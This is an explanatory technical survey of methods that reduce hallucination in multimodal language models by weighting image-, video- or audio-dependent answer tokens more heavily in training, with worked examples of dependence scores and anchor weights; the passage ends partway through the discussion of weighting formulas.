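# Reducing hallucination in multimodal language models by reweighting answer tokens in the training loss: methods and evidence

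## How multimodal models learn answers, and what counts as hallucination

A multimodal language model accepts images, video or audio alongside text and replies in text. These models caption photographs, answer questions about medical scans and describe what happens in a recording. Sometimes a reply mentions a person who is not in the photograph or a sound that is not on the recording, which researchers call hallucination. One family of remedies keeps the model's architecture but changes the training loss, the number that training reduces, so that the words of an answer that depend on the image or recording count for more than the rest.

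### From a picture to a predicted word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the technical report on a current model from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pictures must also be converted into vectors.

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes how multimodal models usually process an image. A vision encoder splits the image into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and updates each vector using the others. A small adapter network then converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors of the width the language model uses. The adapter often reduces the number of tokens as well. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it merges each two-by-two block of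 visual features into one token, so a 480-by-480-pixel image with patches of that size gives 900 patches and then 225 visual tokens.

Models process video the same way, frame by frame in chronological order. For sound, an audio encoder condenses a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band at each moment, into tokens. The encoder in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces 6.25 tokens a second, each covering about 160 milliseconds, so a ten-second clip becomes about 62 tokens.

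The language model receives all this as one sequence, with the visual and audio tokens alongside the words of the question. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the computation. In every layer, each position can use information from the positions before it. At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, which gives a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. This computation doesn't require the model to use the visual tokens, so it can rely on the words alone when they make the next word easy to guess.

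The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

probability of token k = exp(logit of k) ÷ sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

The model divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax, which changes how peaked the resulting probability distribution is. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus, the answer so far is "The bus is", and only three continuations are possible.

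| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| yellow | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| blue | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

Halving the temperature is the same as doubling the logits. It sharpens the distribution around whichever token already leads, right or wrong.

### Every label token weighs the same

Training needs a reference answer, here "The bus is red", whose tokens are called label tokens. At each label token, the model receives the input, the question and the preceding label tokens, and assigns a probability to every candidate token. The cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the label token. With the figures above, the loss at "red" is −ln 0.665, or 0.408. If the label token were "yellow", the loss would be 1.408. An optimiser then adjusts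 the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of examples.

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.90, "bus" 0.60 and "is" 0.95. Their losses are then 0.105, 0.511 and 0.051. Adding the loss of 0.408 for "red" gives 1.075 for the whole answer. Vo writes the training objective as this unweighted sum. In *Seeing the Image*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) put a coefficient c in front of each token's loss to show that ordinary training sets c to 1 everywhere. Reducing the loss at "The" by 0.05 therefore lowers the total as much as reducing the loss at "red" by 0.05, although only "red" requires looking at the bus.

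Ordinary training gives every answer token equal weight, but tokens the model already predicts well add little to the loss, so training concentrates on the hard ones. A token can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the image. Xiao and colleagues list "unique" among the caption words barely related to the image, and it is presumably hard to predict because the writer could have picked many other adjectives. Some label tokens are also false, and ordinary training gives them full weight too. The same researchers had three annotators check 100 samples from each of two widely used caption datasets written with the help of GPT models, and about half the samples contained words that contradicted the image.

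The tokens of an answer differ greatly in how much they depend on the input. In *OmniConfess*, Rong, Luo and colleagues (2026) took hallucinated answers from a model that handles text, images, audio and video, removed one input channel at a time, and measured how much each token's probability changed. The fifth of the tokens that changed most accounted for 82% of the total change. The proportion may differ for reference answers, since these were the model's own faulty answers, but equal dependence on the input clearly cannot justify giving every token the same weight in the training loss.

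### What counts as hallucination

A hallucination is a claim in the output that the input does not support. For the photograph of the red bus, "a dog waits beside the bus" is an invented object if there is no dog, and "the bus is blue" is a wrong attribute. "A red vehicle of the bus type is being there" is poor English but not a hallucination. Nor is "a crimson coach", even if the reference answer says "red bus". A training method may therefore improve fluency without improving accuracy, or the reverse.

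Researchers define the finer categories of hallucination differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes wrong colours, sizes, numbers and positions as attribute errors and treats false relations between objects as a separate category. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) instead places number and position errors at the object level. These distinctions matter in practice because some errors are harder to detect than others. In the experiments of *OmniHallu* (2026), automatic detection was easiest for objects and became harder for attributes, then events, then relations.

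Models that process audio can also hallucinate sounds. Selvakumar and colleagues illustrate this with a scene in which a blue car and a woman walking a dog are visible but silent, while an ambulance siren sounds from outside the frame. Asked what it sees and hears, the model reports a car engine and a barking dog but leaves out the siren. The engine and the barking are hallucinations, but the missing siren is an omission, which a measure of hallucination will not count.

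### How researchers count

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, the standard measure of hallucination in image descriptions. It uses photographs from COCO, in which people have labelled objects from 80 everyday categories. A program extracts the objects that a description mentions, allowing for synonyms, and checks them against the labels and human-written captions for the same picture. CHAIR_S is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR_I is the share of object mentions that are invented.

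Suppose a model describes two images. The first description names a bus, a person and a dog, but the image has no dog. The second names a cat and a sofa, which are both present. One of the two descriptions names an absent object, so CHAIR_S is 50%, and one of the five named objects is absent, so CHAIR_I is 20%. Calling a red bus blue would not change either score. Inventing a lamp post wouldn't either, because COCO has no lamp post category.

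A model can also lower its CHAIR scores by saying less. Object recall, the share of the objects present that the description mentions, helps detect this. If the first photograph also contains a traffic light, which the description leaves out, recall over the two pictures is four in five. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) trained a small model, PaliGemma-3b, with an existing method that lets it end its answers sooner. CHAIR_S fell from 51.0% with ordinary training to 15.8%, but average length also fell from 100.7 to 42.2, and recall from 76.3% to 56.1%. Shen and colleagues left this result out of their comparison because they considered it unfair.

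POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" instead of asking for a description. Some questions name absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects, or from those that usually accompany what is in the picture. The last setting, called adversarial, is the hardest. Results are reported as accuracy and as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the answer "yes". F1 needs care because a model that always says "yes" scores 67% on it, but 50% on accuracy, when half the questions concern absent objects. Audio Hallucination QA uses the same kind of question to test models on audio clips.

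Much of the work on video and audio reports overlap metrics instead, which compare the model's wording with that of one or more reference answers. BLEU measures what share of the word sequences in the model's answer, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short. CIDEr represents each text as a vector of its word sequences, gives rare sequences more weight, and averages the cosine similarity between the model's vector and those of the references. *CIDEr* (2014) reports a correlation of 0.98 between CIDEr and human judges on how often one captioning system beat another. Some papers multiply CIDEr scores by 100, so 1.02 in one paper and 102 in another can be the same score. Neither metric checks the model's statements against the image or recording.

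### The language prior and the proposal

The language prior is what the model would predict from the preceding text alone. After "On the table are a plate, a knife and a", the likely next word is "fork", whatever the photograph shows. If there is a fork, the model can be right without having used the photograph, but if there isn't, a model that follows the prior will mention one anyway.

Multimodal models can answer many benchmark questions about images from the text alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Across six benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. This is partly because the benchmark questions give away a good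 deal about the answers, and it does not prove that the models ignore an image when they have one.

A model's expectations can also come from what it recognises in the picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures edited so that familiar things had an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary versions and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people still scored 97.5%. The usual number accounted for 77% of the models' errors. Replacing the animal's name in the question with "animal" barely changed the results. The models recognised the subject in the picture and then answered from general knowledge. Strictly speaking, this is not a language prior, because the expectation depends on the picture.

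The proposed methods estimate how much each label token depends on the image, video, audio or supplied text, and give the tokens that depend on these inputs, called anchor tokens, more influence on training. Each token gets an anchor weight. Logit sharpening multiplies the token's logits by this weight before the softmax, during training only, while loss multiplication multiplies the token's cross-entropy loss by it after the softmax.

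Both versions date from 2024. *M2K-VDG* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used logit sharpening for dialogue about videos, and Xiao and colleagues used loss multiplication for images. The reasoning behind both is that models hallucinate because they rely too much on text and too little on visual and audio input, and that heavier training on anchor tokens will reduce their reliance on text.

### Does hallucination go with reliance on text?

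There is now fairly direct evidence for the first step. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much a model's predictions rely on the image or audio and how much on text. The technique starts from the logit of the token the model produced and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution, until every input token has a share. The shares are then added up for each type of input. Image tokens received 10% of the relevance in LLaVA-1.5-7B over 100 questions about objects in pictures, and audio tokens received 34% in Qwen2-Audio-7B over 100 questions about sounds.

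A question may need only a few image tokens, so a low share is not necessarily a problem. Allouche and Keshet therefore tested the effect of raising it. Their method, LIME, makes small temporary changes to the model's internal representations as it generates each token, to move relevance from text towards the image or audio. The shares rose to 17% and 42%. Among the image questions, the 23 answers that went from wrong to right gained 12.1 percentage points of image relevance on average, while the 11 that stayed wrong gained 3.1. On POPE questions about objects that were present, LIME raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.2% to 90.4%, but accuracy was only 83.4% when the same procedure targeted random tokens. Reducing the relevance of the image tokens lowered accuracy to 82.7%, and reducing it only for the region containing the object lowered accuracy to 79.8%.

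This evidence is stronger than a correlation, but every object in those questions was really in the picture, so a wrong answer meant that the model had failed to acknowledge an object, not that it had invented one. The evidence on invented objects comes from LIME's effect on descriptions. LLaVA's CHAIR_S fell from 52.0% to 42.7%, though recall also fell, from 75.2% to 72.0%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CHAIR_S fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, with a slight gain in recall. In audio, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the random version of Audio Hallucination QA rose from 56.2% to 63.4%. However, Allouche and Keshet ran the reversed and random controls only on the image model, so for audio the link remains an association. LIME also acts during generation, so its success supports the diagnosis but doesn't test any change to the training loss.

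*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found that in 5,000 descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, words for absent objects depended significantly less on the image, on average, than words for objects that were present. But low dependence is not a reliable sign that an object is invented. When Shen and colleagues replaced images with heavily noised copies, the tokens whose probability barely changed included most of the invented objects, but also most of the real ones.

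The audio-visual case fits the diagnosis least well. Selvakumar and colleagues gave videos the wrong soundtrack and found that Qwen2.5-Omni's fidelity to the sound fell from 60% to 23%, even though its internal representations of the audio still held much of the right information. When they blocked the generated words from drawing on the video in the deeper layers, the model described the sound more accurately. If the model reports a bark from a silent dog, the error therefore probably comes more from the picture than from any habit of language.

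## Measuring how far an answer token depends on the input

To favour anchor tokens, a training method must first identify them. Labelling every word of a large training set by hand would take too long, so each method automatically computes a dependence score for every label token. Researchers have done this by comparing the word with the supplied text, by measuring how hard the word is to predict, and by measuring how the prediction changes when they remove the image, video or audio. Nearly all recent methods use the last approach, but they calculate the change in different ways, and the calculation affects which words they favour.

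### Similarity to the supplied text

The earliest of these scores comes from dialogue about text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, trained chat models to base their replies on a supplied Wikipedia passage. Their method, FocusL, uses the model's embedding layer, the table that gives every token its initial vector. It averages the vectors of the passage's tokens and takes the cosine similarity between that average and the vector of each label token:

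score = (token vector · average passage vector) ÷ (length of token vector × length of average passage vector)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Looking up and averaging vectors takes almost no computation. Deng and colleagues chose not to run the passage through the model's encoder, partly because that would slow training.

The score is coarse. The initial vectors ignore context, so a word gets the same score wherever it occurs in the reply, and averaging discards the passage's word order. Averaging can also favour vague words. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the passage had two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). A label token identical to the first passage token would score 0.71, but a token with the vector (1, 1), which matches neither, would score 1. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their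 method may pick out unimportant words.

A high similarity doesn't show that a word is correct either. In one of the paper's examples, the passage mentions a 1997 cheerleading broadcast, which a model with ordinary training dated to 1998. If a reference answer contained that mistake, "1998" would probably score about as high as "1997", because neighbouring years are likely to have similar vectors.

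Liu and colleagues needed a different score for dialogue about videos. Their video and audio features come from separate encoders, whose vectors do not share a coordinate system with the language model's word vectors, so the cosine between a frame and the word "fridge" is meaningless. An adapter can partly align the two kinds of vectors. Xiao and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to individual image patches in a trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and found some of the words printed in the picture. But even a shared coordinate system would not help with an answer such as "yes", because nothing in any frame resembles that word, even if the video shows that a man comes back into the room.

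### Difficulty as a substitute

The first score in M2K-VDG avoids comparing vectors altogether. Liu and colleagues train a model in the ordinary way and then score each label token by how badly that model predicts it:

score = −ln p(with)

p(with) is the probability of the label token given the question, the preceding label tokens and all the other input. The score is the token's cross-entropy loss under the trained model. Liu and colleagues call it perplexity, a term that usually means the exponential of the average loss over a whole text. A new model then trains with weights based on these scores, so the method needs an extra training run unless a suitable model already exists.

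The reasoning is that a model is likely to hallucinate where it predicts the reference answer poorly. Liu and colleagues compared several models on the request "tell me the sequence in which the event occurred?" and found that the words that were hard to predict differed from model to model. They concluded that each model needs its own scores, whereas FocusL's similarity does not reflect what a model has learned to predict.

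A model can assign the reference word a low probability without hallucinating. A model that usually predicts "red bus" will assign "crimson coach" a low probability, though both descriptions are correct. Difficulty also falls as a model learns to use its input. Once it reliably recognises buses, "bus" has a low loss, and a difficulty score no longer distinguishes it from "the".

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty score is sensitive to noise in training and cannot isolate the words that depend on the multimodal input. They illustrate this with a question about whether a man is last seen walking out of frame. Human annotation marks "yes" and "fridge" as the words that depend on the video, while the score picks "him", "toward" and "fridge".

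### Removing what the question explains

Their second score compares two trained models. One receives the question only, and the other also receives the video, the audio and the earlier dialogue:

score = |ln p(without) − ln p(with)|

A word that is hard for both models, such as an unusual adjective, now gets a low score because the two large losses nearly cancel. In the example of the man leaving the frame, "yes" and "fridge" get high scores, which matches the human annotation.

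Liu and colleagues justify the subtraction with causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause X affects an outcome Y. Some of the effect may be direct, and some may pass through an intermediate variable M, called the mediator. The total effect is the change in Y between having X and not having it. To split it, the analysis imagines keeping X while giving M the value it would have had without X:

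total indirect effect = Y(X present, M as usual) − Y(X present, M as if X were absent)

natural direct effect = Y(X present, M as if X were absent) − Y(X absent, M as if X were absent)

The two effects add up to the total effect. In the dialogue setting, X is the question and M is the multimodal input. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 with neither question nor video, 0.50 with only the question, and 0.95 with both. The total effect is 0.65, with 0.20 from the question alone and 0.45 from adding the video. The score measures only the second part, using log probabilities instead of probabilities, so it excludes what the model could have guessed from the wording of the question.

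The causal terminology fits loosely, because a mediator is something the cause produces and a question doesn't produce a video. It is simpler to describe the score as the effect of adding the multimodal input while keeping the question fixed. That input includes the earlier dialogue, so a word can score highly because earlier turns determined it rather than because it is visible in the video. Liu and colleagues point out that changing what the first model receives would isolate the effect of one type of input. For example, if that model also received the dialogue history, the difference would reflect only the video and audio.

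A separately trained question-only model estimates the language prior properly because it has learned the best guesses available from text, whereas a multimodal model with its video removed is handling input unlike what it was trained on. But two training runs end with different parameters even when the data are identical, so some of the measured difference between the two models is due to chance, although Liu and colleagues present the subtraction as a way of avoiding noise. The approach also takes three training runs: one for each scoring model and one for the final model.

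### Keeping the sign

The vertical bars in the formula make every score positive, so a word scores equally highly whether the input makes it ten times more likely or ten times less likely. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Selective Training for Large Vision Language Models via Visual Information Gain*, keep the sign. They also use a single model, which they run once with the image and once with a heavily blurred copy. They define Visual Information Gain for a whole answer as

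gain = ln(perplexity without the image ÷ perplexity with the image)

Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two average losses. If the average loss falls from 2.5 to 1.5 when the model receives the image, perplexity falls from 12.2 to 4.5 and the gain is 1. The average is taken over tokens, so each token has its own gain:

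score = ln p(with) − ln p(without)

This score is the same as Liu and colleagues' second score, but without the absolute value. Lee and Hwang report that one occurrence of "black" in LLaVA's training data scored 6.08, which means the image made the word about 440 times more likely. "Lying" scored 5.99 and "flying" 5.73, while "a" scored 0.03 and the word ending "ize" scored 0.00.

Another test kept the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" fixed and changed the picture. The average gain was 0.923 with a matching picture, 0.409 with a picture of a cat that wasn't white, and −0.520 with a picture of a dog. The average for a whole answer can mislead. The answer is false for the cat that wasn't white, but its average gain is still positive because the words that fit the picture outweigh "white".

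### Different scales for the same change

Xiao and colleagues call their method Contrastive Alignment, or CAL. It also compares one model's output with and without the image, but it uses the logit of the label token:

score = logit(with) − logit(without)

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Proxy Alignment*, use probabilities instead, in a component called Contrastive Modality Optimization, or CMO:

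score = p(with) − p(without)

Shen and colleagues compare a clean image with a noised copy and divide the difference by the larger of the two probabilities:

score = (p(with) − p(without)) ÷ max(p(with), p(without))

This score lies between −1 and 1. Shen and colleagues call a token image-positive if it scores at least 0.25, image-negative if it scores below −0.25, and image-invariant otherwise. A token is therefore image-positive if adding noise to the image lowers its probability by at least a quarter.

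An invented example shows how much the choice of scale matters. A photograph shows a shiny red bus and no dog, but the reference caption is "A gleaming red bus beside a dog". The table uses the same two probabilities for every score, although in practice each method obtains p(without) differently.

| Label token | p(with) | p(without) | Difficulty | Absolute log difference | Logit difference | Probability difference | Relative difference |
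|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| gleaming | 0.004 | 0.002 | 5.52 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| red | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 2.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| bus | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| beside | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| a | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| dog | 0.002 | 0.10 | 6.21 | 3.91 | −3.41 | −0.098 | −0.98 |

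Difficulty ranks "dog" and "gleaming" highest and gives "bus" the same score as "A". The absolute log difference moves "red" and "bus" up but still puts the false word "dog" first. The three signed scores all put "dog" last, but they differ on the order of "red" and "bus" and on whether "gleaming" matters.

The scores disagree about "gleaming" because its probability doubles but stays tiny. A rise from 0.002 to 0.004 has the same log difference and relative difference as a rise from 0.40 to 0.80, but the probability differences are 0.002 and 0.40. Shen and colleagues' cut-offs class "gleaming" as image-positive, like "bus", while Tan and colleagues' score rates it as less dependent on the image than the opening "A". Neither result is wrong, because the first is based on proportional change and the second on absolute change in probability.

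The relative difference and the signed log difference give the same ranking when calculated from the same two probabilities, since both depend only on the ratio between them. The relative difference compresses large values. If an image makes a word 10 times more likely, the relative difference is 0.90 and the log difference is 2.3. If the image makes it 400 times more likely, they are 0.9975 and 6.0.

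The logit column needs an extra assumption because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities do not determine the logits. The logit difference equals the log-probability difference plus the change in the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The table assumes that the image raises this logarithm by 2 at "bus" and by 0.5 everywhere else, which is why "bus" overtakes "red" in the logit column. If the image raised it by 4.5 at "dog", the false word would have a logit difference of +0.59, even though the image makes it fifty times less likely.

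Tan and colleagues object to logits on similar grounds. They suspect CAL is sensitive to the choice of model because each model distributes its logits differently. The objection is sound, but it does not favour probabilities over log-probabilities, since differences in log-probability also remove the arbitrary shift. In practice the shift may often be small. Xiao and colleagues print the scores as a heat map for only one caption. In it, "red truck" and "busy street" stand out, while "a black car", which contradicts the picture, is pale.

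The scores also differ in spread. In samples of 100 cases, about 90% of label tokens had a logit difference below 5 in Xiao and colleagues' models, and about 96% had a probability difference below 0.5 in Tan and colleagues' models. On either scale, a few tokens can score far above the rest, which matters when the scores are turned into weights.

A more recent variant, in *A Visual Dependence-Aware Framework for Multimodal Unsupervised Continual Post-Training* (2026), divides the drop in loss by the sum of the two losses:

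score = (loss without − loss with) ÷ (loss without + loss with)

This reduces the scores of hard words. "Gleaming" gets 0.06, "red" 0.69 and "bus" 0.84. It also exaggerates tiny changes in the probability of easy words. A token whose probability rises from 0.98 to 0.99 scores 0.34, although the image has barely affected it.

### What "without the image" means, and what it costs

The methods also differ in how they remove the image. CAL uses an attention mask to block the text from attending to the image tokens. Xiao and colleagues also tried hiding 50%, 70% or 90% of the image patches and blurring the image, which gave somewhat worse results on most benchmarks after training. Partial removal can leave clues to the answer. If a blurred bus still looks red, for example, the model can keep favouring "red", and the score then understates how much that word depends on the image.

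Shen and colleagues add random noise at step 900 on a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1,000 is pure noise. They chose this level so that the model could still detect a little of the image. Lower noise levels moved the scores towards zero, so a cut-off of 0.25 would label fewer tokens image-positive. The labels "positive", "invariant" and "negative" therefore depend on the noise level.

| Score | Comparison | Reported or implied cost |
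|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues: cosine similarity | none | vector lookups only |
| Liu and colleagues: difficulty | none | one extra training run |
| Liu and colleagues: absolute log difference | separate question-only model | two extra training runs |
| Xiao and colleagues: logit difference | image tokens masked | 22–23% more training time |
| Tan and colleagues: probability difference | text only | 15% or 33% more for their whole method |
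| Shen and colleagues: relative difference | noised image | about 20% more training time |
| Lee and Hwang: signed log difference | blurred image | about 6 hours on eight GPUs, once |

Running the model a second time takes less compute than a full training step because it doesn't compute gradients. The second run increased Xiao and colleagues' training time for LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 15.6 to 19.1 hours. They note that their code still processes the masked image tokens, so leaving them out would save time.

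The extra training time that Tan and colleagues' method needs is uncertain because their published times do not add up. They list 1.37 and 6 hours for the two stages of ordinary training but give a total of 6.37 hours instead of 7.37. Their method took 8.47 hours, which is 33% more than the stated total but 15% more than the correct one. Both percentages include the time for a separate stage of language training unrelated to the scores.

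Lee and Hwang score the whole dataset before training starts and can reuse the scores for later runs, but the scores stay fixed while the model changes. Xiao et al. and Shen et al. instead recompute the scores for every batch using the model in training, so the scores depend on how well trained that model is. Shen et al. wait until halfway through training by default, because they consider earlier scores inaccurate. Xiao et al. assume that a model can distinguish image-dependent words from others as soon as its adapter has been trained, and they found no significant difference in results when they started from a fully trained model.

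All these comparisons measure how much the scoring model uses the image, not how much the correct answer depends on it. Suppose a video clearly shows the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the model cannot follow the action and gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 with or without the video. Every comparison then gives "yes" a score of zero, although it is the kind of word the model needs to learn to ground in the video. Difficulty does a little better, giving "yes" a score of 0.69.

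### Dependence, difficulty, visibility and truth

A label token can depend on the input, be hard to predict, name something visible, or be true, and it can have some of these properties without the others. The table gives some examples.

| Label token | Hard to predict? | Effect of the image on its probability | Names something visible? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gleaming", for a shiny bus | yes | small rise | yes | yes |
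| "Wii", after "Nintendo", for a Wii console | no | almost none | yes | yes |
| "yes", where the video settles the question | no | rise | no | yes |
| "dog", where there is none | yes | fall | no | no |
| "fork", at a laid table without a fork | no | rise | no | no |

*PEAR* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, calculates dependence and difficulty separately for each token. Difficulty is again −ln p(with). Dependence is r − ln r − 1, where r is p(without) divided by p(with). Dependence is zero when the image changes nothing and positive otherwise, so, like Liu and colleagues' score, it doesn't show whether the image made the token more or less likely. In the invented caption, it would be 1.4 for "red" and 45 for "dog". *PEAR* applies it to words the model has generated, which seldom have a probability as low as 0.002, and compresses large values with a logarithm.

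Shen and colleagues describe a caption containing "Nintendo Wii console". The first piece, "N", and the last word, "console", are image-positive. The pieces in between are image-invariant, because they usually follow one another whatever the picture shows. For example, if adding the image raises the probability of "N" from 0.02 to 0.70 and that of each piece in between from 0.98 to 0.99, the differences in log probability are 3.56 and 0.01.

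In one sense the scores are right, since choosing "N" requires looking at the picture. But a word with a low score may still be relevant to the picture. The second mention of a bus in a long caption would score low for the same reason. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) found that the image's influence on the next token fell sharply as models wrote more of their answer, so contrast scores will tend to be higher for words near the beginning of long answers.

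Shen and colleagues report that about 95% of hallucinated objects appear within three tokens of an image-invariant token, but only about half within three tokens of an image-positive one. Most tokens are image-invariant, so almost any word in a description will have one nearby, which makes it hard to conclude much from where hallucinations occur.

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.50 from the question alone and 0.95 with the video. Its difficulty is only 0.05, so it gets almost no weight under that score. Its log difference is 0.64, slightly less than for "gleaming", although the answer depends entirely on the video. This is because a word that starts at 0.50 can at most double in probability, which limits its log difference to 0.69, while a word that starts at 0.002 can gain more than 6. The probability difference is 0.45, which would rank "yes" well above most words in an ordinary caption.

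This may explain why Lee and Hwang's scores centre on zero for POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. They interpret that result as a balance between visual evidence and textual cues, but a correct "yes" or "no" can gain little on a log scale even when the question can be answered only from the image.

The sign of the score matters most when the image makes a false label less likely. The absolute log difference gives "dog", the one false word in the caption, the highest score, so a training method that emphasises high scores would emphasise that word most. The signed scores avoid this. Xiao and colleagues' check showed that false labels are common in captions written by other models.

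Scores that compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the image have the same weakness as the absolute difference. *Not All Tokens See Equally* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the difference in log probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probability with the image. *Look Again, Think Slowly* uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses another divergence of this kind, alongside a score based on how much attention each token pays to the image. The divergences are never negative and do not depend on which token is the label. If the image changes the expected word after "beside a" from "dog" to "lamp", the position scores highly even when the reference answer says "dog".

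The sign of a contrast score does not help identify a false label that the image makes more likely. A picture of a table with plates and knives makes "fork" more likely even if there is no fork. If the probability of "fork" rises from 0.02 to 0.40, its log difference is 3.0, its probability difference is 0.38 and its relative difference is 0.95, so it counts as a strong anchor token under every contrast score. Models tend to hallucinate objects that usually accompany what is in the picture, so these false labels are probably more harmful than an obviously misplaced dog. "Nintendo" may be another example. Shen and colleagues say the console's brand is hard to make out, yet the image made "N" more likely.

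The opposite error occurs when an image makes a correct label less likely, as it can with the four-eared rabbits that Alzahrani and colleagues showed to models. Without a picture, a model asked how many ears the animal has might give "four" a probability of 0.15. Once it recognises a rabbit, that might fall to 0.03. "Four" is correct and only the image can supply it, but its signed log difference is −1.6. The absolute score would be 1.6, so dropping the sign helps in this case. A negative score shows that the image and the label push the model towards different answers, but not which of the two the model has misread.

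The evidence that these scores find the right tokens in real data is mostly selected examples: one dialogue from Liu and colleagues, one caption from Xiao and colleagues, and short lists of words from Lee and Hwang. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear quantitative way to separate relevant, irrelevant and contradictory words. A direct test would compare the scores with independent labels across many answers. Tan and colleagues came close by having GPT-4.1 sort the words in 100 captions from each of two datasets into visually relevant words and words that reflect language habits. However, they used these labels to track changes in the loss during training, not to check the scores.

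## Turning scores into weights and weights into a sharper softmax

Dependence scores cannot serve directly as weights in the training loss because some are negative, and a negative weight would train the model to make the label token less likely. Their scales also differ between methods. Each method therefore converts its scores into anchor weights before using them to sharpen the logits or multiply the loss. Multiplying the loss makes every token with a weight above 1 count for more, but sharpening the logits does this only for tokens the model still predicts badly.

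### From scores to weights

Liu and colleagues add each token's share of the answer's total score to 1:

anchor weight = 1 + token's score ÷ total score of the answer

The shares add up to 1, so the average weight in an answer of N label tokens is 1 + 1/N, which is 1.125 for 8 tokens and 1.01 for 100. Longer answers spread the same extra weight over more tokens. If a quarter of the tokens are equally strong anchors and the rest score zero, each anchor gets a weight of 1.5 in an 8-token answer but only 1.04 in a 100-token answer, so on long image descriptions the method would be almost the same as ordinary training.

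Liu and colleagues used the method on short answers. Most answers in AVSD10, a set of dialogues about everyday videos, have five to nine words. Answers in NExT-OE, which asks about outdoor activities, have fewer than four, and answers in MUSIC-AVQA, which asks about musical performances, have one. A single label token always gets a weight of 2, because its share of the total is 100% whatever its score. If the marker that ends the answer also counts as a label token, the word still gets nearly 2, because the end of a one-word answer is easy to predict with or without the video. So on MUSIC-AVQA the dependence scores hardly matter, and the method effectively doubles almost all the logits during training.

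Dividing by the total also discards information about how much the answer as a whole depends on the video. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 give the same weights (1.25, 1.5 and 1.25) as scores of 1, 2 and 1. An answer that can be worked out from the question alone therefore gets as much extra weight as one that requires the video. *PEAR* has a similar property, because it rescales the scores within each response so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest almost 1.

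Deng and colleagues avoid this by computing each weight from the token's own similarity to the supplied passage, without reference to the rest of the answer. They tried three formulas for FocusL:

- threshold: 2 if the similarity is at least 0.5, otherwise 1
- linear: 1 + similarity
- logarithmic: 1 − ln(1 − similarity + λ), with λ = 0.01

| Similarity | Threshold | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
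| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.17 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.61 |

The final method uses the logarithmic formula. The stated reasons are that a threshold is hard to choose and linear weights differ too little to affect training much, whereas the logarithm changes slowly at low similarities and quickly near 1.

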